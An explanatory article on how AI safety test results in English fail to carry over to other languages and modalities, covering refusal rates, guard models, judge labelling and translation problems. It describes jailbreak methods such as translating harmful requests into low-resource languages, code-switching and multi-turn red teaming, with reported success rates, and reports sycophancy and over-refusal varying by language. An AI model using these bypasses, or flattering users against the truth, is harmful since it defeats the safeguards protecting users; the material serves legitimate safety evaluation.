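# How AI safety findings in one language or modality fail to carry over to others

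## What a safety finding is and what it means for it to carry over

A safety finding is a measurement of how a particular AI model responds to a set of requests under certain conditions. Most findings concern chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take a message and write a reply. A tester sends the model hundreds of requests that it should decline, such as requests for help with fraud or a weapon, then labels each reply and publishes the result as a percentage. The tester usually types every request in English. But people also write to the same model in Swahili or Bengali, show it photographs, talk to it, and have it use other software to carry out tasks.

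A finding carries over when it holds, within a stated margin, in a language or modality where nobody measured it. A modality is the form a request or answer takes: text, image, speech, code or tool call (an instruction the model issues to another program).

A typical safety finding is that a model refuses 95% of the requests in a test set. To judge whether that rate would hold for other requests, a reader needs to know at least five more things: the language, the modality, the kinds of harm, the exact version of the model, and who or what labelled the replies.

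*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found that 50.6% of the safety papers that study only English never name the language. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology inside a chat model.) For some models, this omission matters a great deal. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and Google's Gemma-2-9B both refused all 100 harmful prompts in English. In Somali, Llama refused 7 of 100 and Gemma refused 60.

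Text is similarly the default modality. Of the 37 benchmarks (standard test sets) that Mustafa and Wu (2026) examined in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, 34 contain only text.

A safety test can lose whole categories of harm before it starts. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 harmful requests from existing collections and kept the 190 that passed their automatic checks. The checks removed all 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. The refusal rate on the remaining 190 is therefore almost useless as evidence about biological harm.

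The model version matters because later training can change which requests a model refuses, even when the training text is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), one pass of such training often doubled the rate at which Gemma-3-1B complied with harmful requests. The effect varied by training language, and only Irish produced no sharp rise.

Labels mostly come from a judge model, a language model that marks another model's answer as safe, unsafe or refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compared its judge's labels with human labels on 600 answers and found that they agreed on 92.5%. The judge's mistakes were more often answers it marked as refusals when people did not. An error of that size could account for a 5-point difference between two languages, but it hardly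 matters when the difference is 90 points.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web and in many languages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites are in English. After pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. It learns to refuse in a later and much smaller stage of training.

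*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classic training method. People write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the chat model learns to imitate them. Then people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people ranking answers prefer a polite refusal when a prompt asks how to make a poison, the chat model learns to refuse politely. The prompts were "mostly English".

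OpenAI has since changed what it rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method used for GPT-5. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a dangerous answer scores zero however helpful it is. A harmless overview of a sensitive subject can score higher than a refusal.

Material for this stage is scarce outside English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) catalogued 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts*, and 113 of them are in English only. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most methods depend on large labelled datasets that most languages lack. Outsiders can rarely check the mix of languages used for a particular product. Among 20 multilingual models with published reports, Yong and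 colleagues found only five whose reports describe safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worried in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that a model's refusals may not extend to all the languages it knows. A model learns languages in pretraining, but it learns to refuse afterwards, mostly in English.

Refusal training in English seems to spread to other European languages, but unevenly, and the English score seems to be a poor guide to how well it spreads. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took two Llama models whose refusals others had removed by deleting a single direction in the models' internal activations, and taught them to refuse again with 2,889 English examples. In the larger model, unsafe answers fell from 81% to 0.05% in English,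 but only from 73% to 20% in Slovenian. Training on examples in all twelve of the study's languages brought Slovenian down to 1.5%, but it also used twelve times as much data, so language was not the only thing that changed. In the smaller model, training on English alone did slightly better on average than training on all twelve languages.

### Refusals, unsafe answers and resource level

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. On harmless requests, it measures over-refusal, which can also vary by language. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o declined none of 400 ordinary medical questions in English and 2% of them in Zulu.

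The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A jailbreak is any way of presenting a request that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translation alone worked as a jailbreak on GPT-4 79% of the time.

The refusal rate and the unsafe-response rate need not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither refusals nor unsafe, such as a harmless overview of the kind that OpenAI now rewards or a reply that misses the point. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent seven commercial models single harmful requests in English and four African languages. Plain translation rarely worked any more, and only DeepSeek's model exceeded 10% unsafe answers in any language.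 Language did affect the mix of harmful, harmless and irrelevant replies, but they found no significant effect on harm once they merged the harmless and irrelevant groups. With only 47 prompts, they could have missed a modest effect.

A tester can use the unsafe-response rate to check whether a finding carries over. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared English requests with translated variants averaged over 60 languages. If the stated margin is 5 percentage points, the English result carries over for Qwen3.5-27B (0.5% unsafe in English, 0.4% translated) but not for Olmo-3.1-32B (0% and 13.7%). It also doesn't carry over for Llama-3.3-70B, where the unsafe rate was higher in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). The variants also changed specific details of the requests, so language was not the only difference, and an average over 60 languages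 can hide a high unsafe rate in one of them.

Researchers sort languages by resource level, the amount of text available for training. They usually measure this by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Deng and colleagues introduced the cutoffs below to jailbreak testing, and Aziz and colleagues used them in a study of 23 languages and three small open models.

| Resource level | Share of web text | Examples | Harmful requests refused, Aziz and colleagues |
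|---|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | English, German, Chinese, Polish | 87.9% |
| Medium | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba | 43.9% |

Share of Common Crawl is a crude measure of a language's resources. Common Crawl (2024) runs its language detector on HTML pages only and counts each page under one primary language. The bottom tier is also very wide. Marx and Dunaiski give shares of 0.0095% for Afrikaans and 0.0007% for isiXhosa, a thirteenfold difference within one label. The label doesn't track the number of speakers either. Mustafa and Wu point out that Bengali is commonly counted as low-resource despite having some 230 million native speakers, and they would distinguish scarcity of training text from scarcity of tests and of research institutions. Authors also disagree on how to label the same language, as with Polish, which is high-resource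 in the table above but low-resource for Krasnodębska and colleagues.

### From request to percentage in six links

Six things have to happen between a request and a published percentage, and a finding can fail to carry over at any of them.

1. **Encoding.** Software turns letters, pixels or sound into the numerical units that the model computes with. When this breaks, the model answers a damaged version of the request, or returns nothing.
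2. **Recovery of meaning.** The model works out what the person wants. A break looks like an answer to some other question, or a translation of the request in place of a reply to it.
3. **Recognition of harm.** The model's internal state comes to mark the request off from a harmless one. A break looks like a fluent, relevant, harmful answer.
4. **Refusal.** That internal mark tips the model into declining. A break looks exactly like a break at link 3.
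5. **Answer.** The model writes its reply. When this breaks, the model goes along with the request but the text is garbled, cut off or too vague to use.
6. **Grading.** A person or judge model labels the reply. A break shows when the percentage moves with a change of judge while the replies stay the same.

Breaks at links 1, 2 and 5 tend to lower the unsafe-response rate, so a model that reads a language badly can do well on a safety test in it. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same 105 harmful tasks in Toki Pona, a constructed language with a tiny vocabulary, and in a simple letter-shifting cipher. Three answers (2.9%) were unsafe in each. But the replies showed that the model had identified the task and taken it as the thing to respond to in 96.2% of the cipher cases and only 15.2% of the Toki Pona cases. The cipher result is therefore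 evidence that the model refuses, while the Toki Pona result is mostly evidence that it did not understand the tasks.

To test whether models give more unsafe answers when they understand a request better, Jiang and colleagues rewrote the Toki Pona requests in progressively more explicit English. All six models recovered the task more often, by 15 to 41 points, but the rate of unsafe answers did not move in the same direction across models. So poor comprehension can hide a weakness at links 3 and 4, but does not necessarily do so.

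Links 3 and 4 are hard to separate without examining the model's internals. Aziz and colleagues did this and found that an internal signal of harmfulness, learned from high-resource languages, still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones, often when the model went on to answer. This suggests that many failures occur at link 4, at least in small models from 2024.

Link 5 produces more unusable answers than a single percentage suggests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited Igbo and Swahili answers from models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one set-up, it classed 35.2% as garbled or barely fluent, 9.4% as misunderstandings and 16.6% as generic, though some of the generic ones may have been deliberate evasions. Testers can also make answers unusable by setting the length limit too low. Zhou and colleagues found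 that a limit of 1,024 tokens, or word pieces, cut off 10% of one model's replies and affected some language mixes more than others. Raising the limit to 4,096 almost eliminated the problem. At link 6, both of Zhou and colleagues' judge models agreed with people more often about refusals than about unsafe answers, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

### Raw gap and conditional bypass rate

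Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in another language, L. Five get unsafe answers in English and 20 in L. Of those 20, 17 had received safe answers in English. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Unsafe in L | Safe in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Safe in English | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raw gap is the difference between the two unsafe-response rates, 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points. The conditional bypass rate counts only the 95 requests that the model answered safely in English. It answered 17 of those unsafely in L, so the rate is 17/95 = 17.9%.

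The raw gap and the conditional rate differ for two reasons. The raw gap is the 17 requests that went from safe to unsafe minus the 2 that went the other way, or 15, while the conditional rate counts all 17. The conditional rate also excludes from its denominator the 5 requests that failed in English, because they had no safe answer to lose. If every English answer had been safe, the two measures would be equal.

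If 5 requests failed in English and 5 entirely different ones failed in L, the raw gap would be zero, but the conditional rate would be 5/95, or 5.3%. The raw gap is useful for comparing the overall level of harm in two languages, while the conditional rate is useful to a developer who has fixed every English failure and wants to know what is left in L.

The conditional rate needs a baseline, though. Chat models usually answer with some randomness, so a second run of the same English requests would also turn a few safe answers unsafe. If 2 of the 95 changed in that second run, about 2 of the 17.9 points would be due to randomness rather than language.

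Neither measure corrects for requests that the model failed to understand. If the model understood only 40 of the 100 requests in L, and all 20 unsafe answers came from those 40, then it gave unsafe answers to half of the requests it understood.

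## Refusals and filters when a request is translated

In 2023, two research groups tested GPT-4 on translated requests, and both found that it gave harmful answers more often in languages with little text on the web. One group reported a success rate of 79% and the other a threefold risk, and later papers still quote both figures. The underlying results agree closely, even though the two figures look far apart.

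### Two experiments on GPT-4

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages, four at each resource level. They sent each translation to GPT-4 once, with randomness switched off, and translated the reply back into English. People then labelled each reply as a bypass (the model engaged with the request), a rejection or unclear.

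| Language | Bypass | Rejection | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it got through in at least one of these four low-resource languages. Individual languages averaged 35%, and none reached 79%. A request that got through at all did so in about 1.8 of the four languages on average.

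The pooled figure is the right one for an attacker, who can try one language after another and pay Google about two cents per thousand characters for translation. For a Zulu speaker, the relevant figure is the 53% for Zulu alone. The pooled figure is also unfair to compare with the English one, because each request got four attempts in the pooled count and only one in English.

GPT-4 also gave many unclear replies in Hmong and Guarani, often just naming the language or translating the request into English. When it did engage with the request, its answers tended to be less detailed than those a popular English jailbreak prompt produced.

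Deng and colleagues built a test set called MultiJail, with 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, three from each resource level. Native speakers translated the prompts. The researchers translated the replies into English, and GPT-4 then judged them.

| Unsafe-response rate | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
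| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

The threefold risk is the ratio of the last column to the high-resource one. For ChatGPT, much of the increase comes from Bengali, where 28.3% of answers were unsafe. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged about 8.3%, below the medium-resource average.

Both groups tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali, among other languages. Yong and colleagues found a bypass rate of 13.3% in Bengali and Deng and colleagues an unsafe-response rate of 12.7%, despite using different prompts, translators and labellers. So the gap between 79% and 10% comes mostly from pooling and from testing Zulu and Scots Gaelic instead of Swahili and Javanese, and has little to do with how GPT-4 behaved in a given language.

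Deng and colleagues also counted the prompts that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. For GPT-4, the share was 27.3%, and it rose to 79.05% when they attached an English jailbreak text to every prompt. This is a different measure from the other 79%. With the jailbreak text attached, GPT-4 answered 28% of prompts unsafely even in English, compared with an average of 41% in the other languages, and resource level made much less difference.

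### What small open models do in place of refusing

Marx and Dunaiski's 2026 results suggest that plain translation has since become a much weaker attack on commercial models. Small open models can still be much less safe in other languages than in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful prompts in English, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. Japanese has plenty of text on the web, so scarcity of text can't be the whole explanation. The paper's remedy, a direct edit to a small part of the model's weights, reduced the count to 0 in English and 81 in Japanese, but only to 144 in Bengali, and slightly raised it in Hebrew.

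Models can be less safe in English than in another language. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were more likely to produce harmful content in English than in Chinese. A survey, *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reports an average gap of 21.7% in attack success rates between the two languages.

*SomaliBench Eval* found that when switching to Somali stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, the models rarely gave harmful answers instead. Its author, Khalid Yusuf Dahir, tested four small open models on 100 pairs of harmful prompts. A Claude model sorted nearly all the replies into three groups, and Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the few it declined to judge.

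| Model | Refused, English → Somali | Complied, English → Somali | Unclear, English → Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 7 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 → 5 | 17 → 4 | 0 → 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 → 25 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 → 60 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 30 |

The refusal rate collapsed for three of the four models and fell by 40 points for Gemma. But the unsafe-response rate did not change for Qwen and fell by 13 points for Aya. A developer who tracked only unsafe responses would conclude that Aya is safer in Somali than in English.

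In Dahir's control test of 50 harmless Somali prompts, Qwen answered none helpfully, Llama and Aya 2% each, and Gemma 32%. Aya also refused 34% of them. Most of these models can't hold a conversation in Somali. Gemma, the most competent of the four, wrote all nine of the coherent harmful answers in Somali. The other answers that counted as compliance were mostly short assertions, code-heavy mixtures or broken text.

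### Longer conversations

All of these tests send a single message, whereas people usually keep talking. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with automated conversations in seven languages. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures. A second language model played the user and wrote each message in English. Software translated the message into the target language, the tested model replied in that language, and software translated the reply back into English so that the user model could write its next message and a judge model could assess the reply. A conversation counted as a successful attack if any of its five replies was unsafe.

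Averaged over the six models, the success rate was 41% in English, 45% in Spanish, 53% in German, 59% in Arabic, 66% in Hindi and 71% in Japanese. Counting any unsafe reply out of five raises these rates, but English also got five chances, so the comparison between languages is fair, unlike the one based on the pooled 79%. In English, the models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one. A test made of single English messages therefore misses both the failures that appear in other languages and those that appear over several turns.

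Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the six models in English but worsened the most in Japanese. Its attack success rate rose from 27% to 65%, which is higher than any of the six models had in English. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large 2 were about as safe in Spanish and French as in English, but much less safe in Japanese.

Official language support was a poor predictor of safety. Meta lists Hindi, but not Arabic, among the languages that Llama supports, but all four Llama models were safer in Arabic than in Hindi.

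### Requests that mix languages

Bilingual people often switch languages within a sentence (code-switching). In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested an extreme form of this. They gave GPT-4o each MultiJail prompt in all ten languages and had it blend them into one request, which contained 7.8 languages on average. Hardly anyone writes like that, so we learn more about an attack from the results than about ordinary bilingual use.

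GPT-4o's unsafe-response rate was 14% in English, 21% in Javanese and 26% for prompts that mixed languages. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the rates were 18%, 37% and 43%. The mixed prompts may have drawn more unsafe responses because models understand them better than prompts written only in a low-resource language. Llama-3-8B gave relevant replies to 78% of the mixed prompts but only 55% of the Javanese ones. A mixed prompt may contain enough familiar words to convey the request while still being unlike anything in the model's refusal training.

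Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception. It gave unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts in English, 13% in Korean and only 3% in mixed languages. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the model on these prompts, since most of MultiJail comes from a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic published. If so, Claude's low rates may not hold for prompts outside its training data.

Results from different studies are hard to compare even when the prompts are identical. On the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, Deng and colleagues measured an unsafe-response rate of 0.6% for GPT-3.5, while Yoo and colleagues, using a later version of the model and a different judge, measured 15.4%. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between languages that either group reported, so only comparisons within a study are good evidence.

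### Agreeing with the user

Other behaviours that developers train into chat models, besides refusal, may also weaken outside English. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is true or safe. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages, using 1.1 million test items on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities.

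They didn't let the models write anything. For each prompt they prepared two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and computed how probable the model found each. The score of a reply with N tokens t₁ to t_N is its average log-probability per token:

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

If the agreeing reply scores higher, the item counts as sycophantic. Averaging over tokens keeps a reply from scoring higher just because it is shorter. The method also avoids the problem in the Somali test, where most of the output was too garbled to label.

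Shah and colleagues tested five "zero-shot" languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the usual chat training data. Every model was more sycophantic in these than in high-resource languages, by between 11 points (Llama-3.1-8B) and 36 points (Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages). In the middle tier, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 were about as sycophantic as in high-resource languages. Targeted training seems to have helped only in the languages it covered.

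Dangerous topics got no extra protection. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the increase was 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on safety-critical ones.

In the forced choice, a model that can't read a language should prefer each reply about half the time, so a rise towards 50% could reflect incomprehension. Incomprehension wouldn't explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics in zero-shot languages, unless the agreeing replies also happened to use more predictable wording. The forced choice also only measures a model's preference between two prepared texts, which may differ from what it would write to a user.

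### How a guard model works

Most of the tests so far concern the chat model itself. A commercial service often adds a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the chat model or answers before they reach the user. The service can then block the request or withhold the answer.

A harmful answer gets through only if the chat model writes it and the guard model misses it, so weaknesses in the two multiply. Suppose the chat model answers 2% of harmful requests unsafely in English and the guard misses a tenth of those answers. Then 0.2% of requests lead to harm. If the rates in another language are 20% and a half, 10% of requests do, which is fifty times as many. (The numbers are invented.)

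Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical recent safety filter. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team further trained ordinary Qwen3 chat models on 1.19 million labelled examples. The filter receives a list of harm categories and a conversation, and writes the label "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The operator decides whether to block content labelled controversial. A second version scores an answer token by token, so a service can cut the answer off midway.

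Labelled examples are scarce outside English and Chinese, so developers translate existing ones. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Of these, 1.47 million are machine translations of an English dataset, and each translation kept the label of its English original. The rest are real conversations between people and chat models.

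To see whether that was reasonable, Kumar and colleagues had three people per language label 50 items in both English and translation. The majority labels for the two versions almost always matched (an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect), so translation preserved the labels well. But the people agreed with one another much less about what was harmful, with a score of 0.46.

Guard models' stated language counts can mean different things. PolyGuard was trained on all 17 of its languages. Qwen3Guard's stated coverage is 119 languages, but Chinese and English make up 49% of its training data, and thirteen languages together make up 94%. Even if the remaining examples were spread evenly over the other 106 languages, each would have only about 630. In most of those languages, the guard's performance has to depend on what the underlying chat model had already learned.

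### Claimed coverage against tests

Multilingual training does help on conventional tests. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged), on a scale of 0 to 100. WildGuard, trained on English data, scored 93.9 in English but 17.3 in Arabic. The largest version of the multilingual Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, scored 91.5 in English, 88.2 in Arabic, and 83.6 across the languages that the comparison does not list separately.

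Tests with local content are harder. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is built from questions that 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a short set of rules for how an assistant should respond, and other models wrote one conversation that obeyed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into ten African languages, then discarded poor translations, leaving 2,307 test items.

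| F1 | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general chat model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

About half of the conversations break their rules, so a filter that flagged everything would score roughly 67. When everything was in an African language, CultureGuard, which its developers trained on culturally adapted data in nine languages, only matched that score, and PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard scored below it. PolyGuard's steady scores across the columns mean little, because it did badly in English too.

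The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first three guards, which apply their own fixed harm categories and can't accept new rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and a general chat model can accept them, and both did far better. But they also lost about 18 or 19 points between English and full localisation, and a larger, 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 95.1 to 52.0.

UbuntuGuard's subject matter is local, but its wording is machine-translated from English. Native speakers checked samples in four of the languages, with only one checker per language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) uses hate-speech cases that native speakers wrote or checked in eleven languages. It tests whether a guard can rank hateful statements without slurs above harmless statements that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn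 it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 0.84 in English, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard's scores were almost the same, although it was trained on both Arabic and Hindi. Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful statements in English and 77% in the romanised Hindi. A smaller Qwen3Guard scored lower in nine of the languages but about the same in Arabic and Hindi, so the gap between languages was wider for the larger model.

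The same Qwen3Guard scored 88.2 in Arabic on RTP-LX. A guard can apparently learn to spot openly toxic text in a language without learning to distinguish hostile text from text that only resembles it. Sabadin and colleagues point out that both guards were built to screen requests to chat models, not to moderate hate speech. That makes the absolute scores less informative, but it doesn't explain why they drop so far between English and Arabic. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that builds safety-detection software.

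*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a test on conversations about asylum in which guards gave different scores when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English.

Developers have two main alternatives to training on translated English. One is to collect local data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small classifier for Singapore that covers local harm categories and the local mix of English and other languages. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding naively translated training data made it worse. The other alternative is to translate each incoming message into English and classify it there. In a comparison that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did for most low-resource languages.

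### How much of the safety comes from the filter

An outside tester usually sees only the combined result of a chat model and its filter. DeepSeek tested its own models in 50 languages with and without the filter, and published both sets of results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek's filter, which it calls a risk control system, first checks each conversation against a list of keywords. Conversations that match are sent to DeepSeek-V3, a large general chat model, with instructions to review them, and the service withdraws the answer if the review finds it unsafe. A conversation that matches no keyword is never reviewed, so the filter's coverage of a language depends on the keyword list.

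The test began with 560 questions in Chinese, 20 for each of 28 kinds of harm. DeepSeek translated them into English and then into 50 languages, but it translated only a sample into the less common ones. The full multilingual set has 9,330 questions, so at most 16 languages can have all 560. GPT-4o judged the answers, giving 5 points for a safe and informative answer, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. The score is the percentage of possible points earned.

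DeepSeek reports the rates of unsafe answers and refusals for the original Chinese and English questions. Applying the same scoring to these rates gives a baseline for the 50-language result.

| Score | Chinese and English (calculated) | 50 languages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 80.8 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 89.6 | 86.5 |
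| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.2 |

The filter added about 12 points to R1's score in both columns, so its average benefit carried over from two languages to fifty. It added more to V3's score in the fifty languages than in Chinese and English, making up for part of what the model had lost. This is a better result than the guard models achieved on African languages, probably partly because a large general model makes the final decision. A later DeepSeek model was also the best filter on UbuntuGuard when everything was in an African language.

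On the Chinese and English questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. Refusals rose by 5 percentage points more than unsafe answers fell, so the filter must also have replaced some safe answers with refusals. The score only partly reflects this loss, because a refusal still earns 4 of the 5 points that a safe answer earns.

An average over 50 languages can also hide a low score in one of them. DeepSeek called a language high-risk for a model if the model scored below 60 in it, and found none for R1 even without the filter, one for V3 and two for GPT-4o. But a model that never refuses and gives unsafe answers to 40% of the questions would score 60, so avoiding the high-risk label is weak evidence of safety.

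The filter made the most difference against deliberate attacks. When DeepSeek combined the original questions with jailbreak texts, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter, so the safety rates of DeepSeek's own service do not apply to those copies, even in Chinese and English.

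## How translation and judging distort comparisons between languages

Most multilingual results so far depend on translated prompts and labels from a judge model. Either can make the tested model appear to behave differently in two languages when it doesn't, or hide a real difference. A translator can soften a harmful request, or keep a name or a law that means nothing to speakers of the other language. The judge can make more mistakes in one language than in another.

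### A joint exercise in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union looked for these problems together. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a web page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The results appear in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

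Singapore's institute tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both models were old by the time the results came out. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempted jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, which native speakers checked. Some languages, including Cantonese and Farsi, got only part of the set.

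A third model judged the answers. People then decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Where they disagreed with the model, the published rates use the human label.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result, and most were slightly lower, including those for well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin.

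The differences between languages were larger on some kinds of prompt than on average. Both models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. 98 jailbreak attempts worked in Korean but not in English, and 29 worked only in English. French scores were about 1 point from English overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks.

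English also did worse on privacy overall. The acceptability of English responses was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other, which surprised the institutes. In English, the models often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. But comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap, because the highest of several noisy results is usually high partly by luck.

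When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different labels, their content differed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the annotators judged similar answers differently. For example, the English and French answers to a prompt about disabling copyright protection were similar, but only the French annotator thought the details were specific enough to act on.

### When a translation changes the question

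One English prompt was a request for help to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", which made the request much more innocent. In another Malay prompt, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word.

Some prompts depend on local law. The Cantonese annotator judged answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would infringe that copyright could not do so. Copyright prompts can also measure fluency more than safety. When asked in Telugu for the full text of a poem, one model made up a poem and credited it to a real author.

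The translation rules probably added to the confusion. They required translators to leave names unchanged, so English and Japanese names appeared in Farsi or Telugu sentences. In one Telugu case, a model mistook a Japanese student's name for part of a school's name, then declined to share private information. It received credit for refusing even though it had misread the question. The institutes now recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each culture.

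Shukla, Sharma and colleagues found in *Lost in Translation?* (2026) that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact, while others become distorted or disappear. An audit in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found that 93.6% to 100% of translated requests kept their harmful intent, depending on the language. The requests that lost it, like a judge's errors, matter mainly when the gap between languages is small. But bad translations tend to matter out of proportion to their number. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that they were over-represented among the MultiJail prompts with the most extreme gaps between languages.

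### Answers in the wrong language, garbled or cut short

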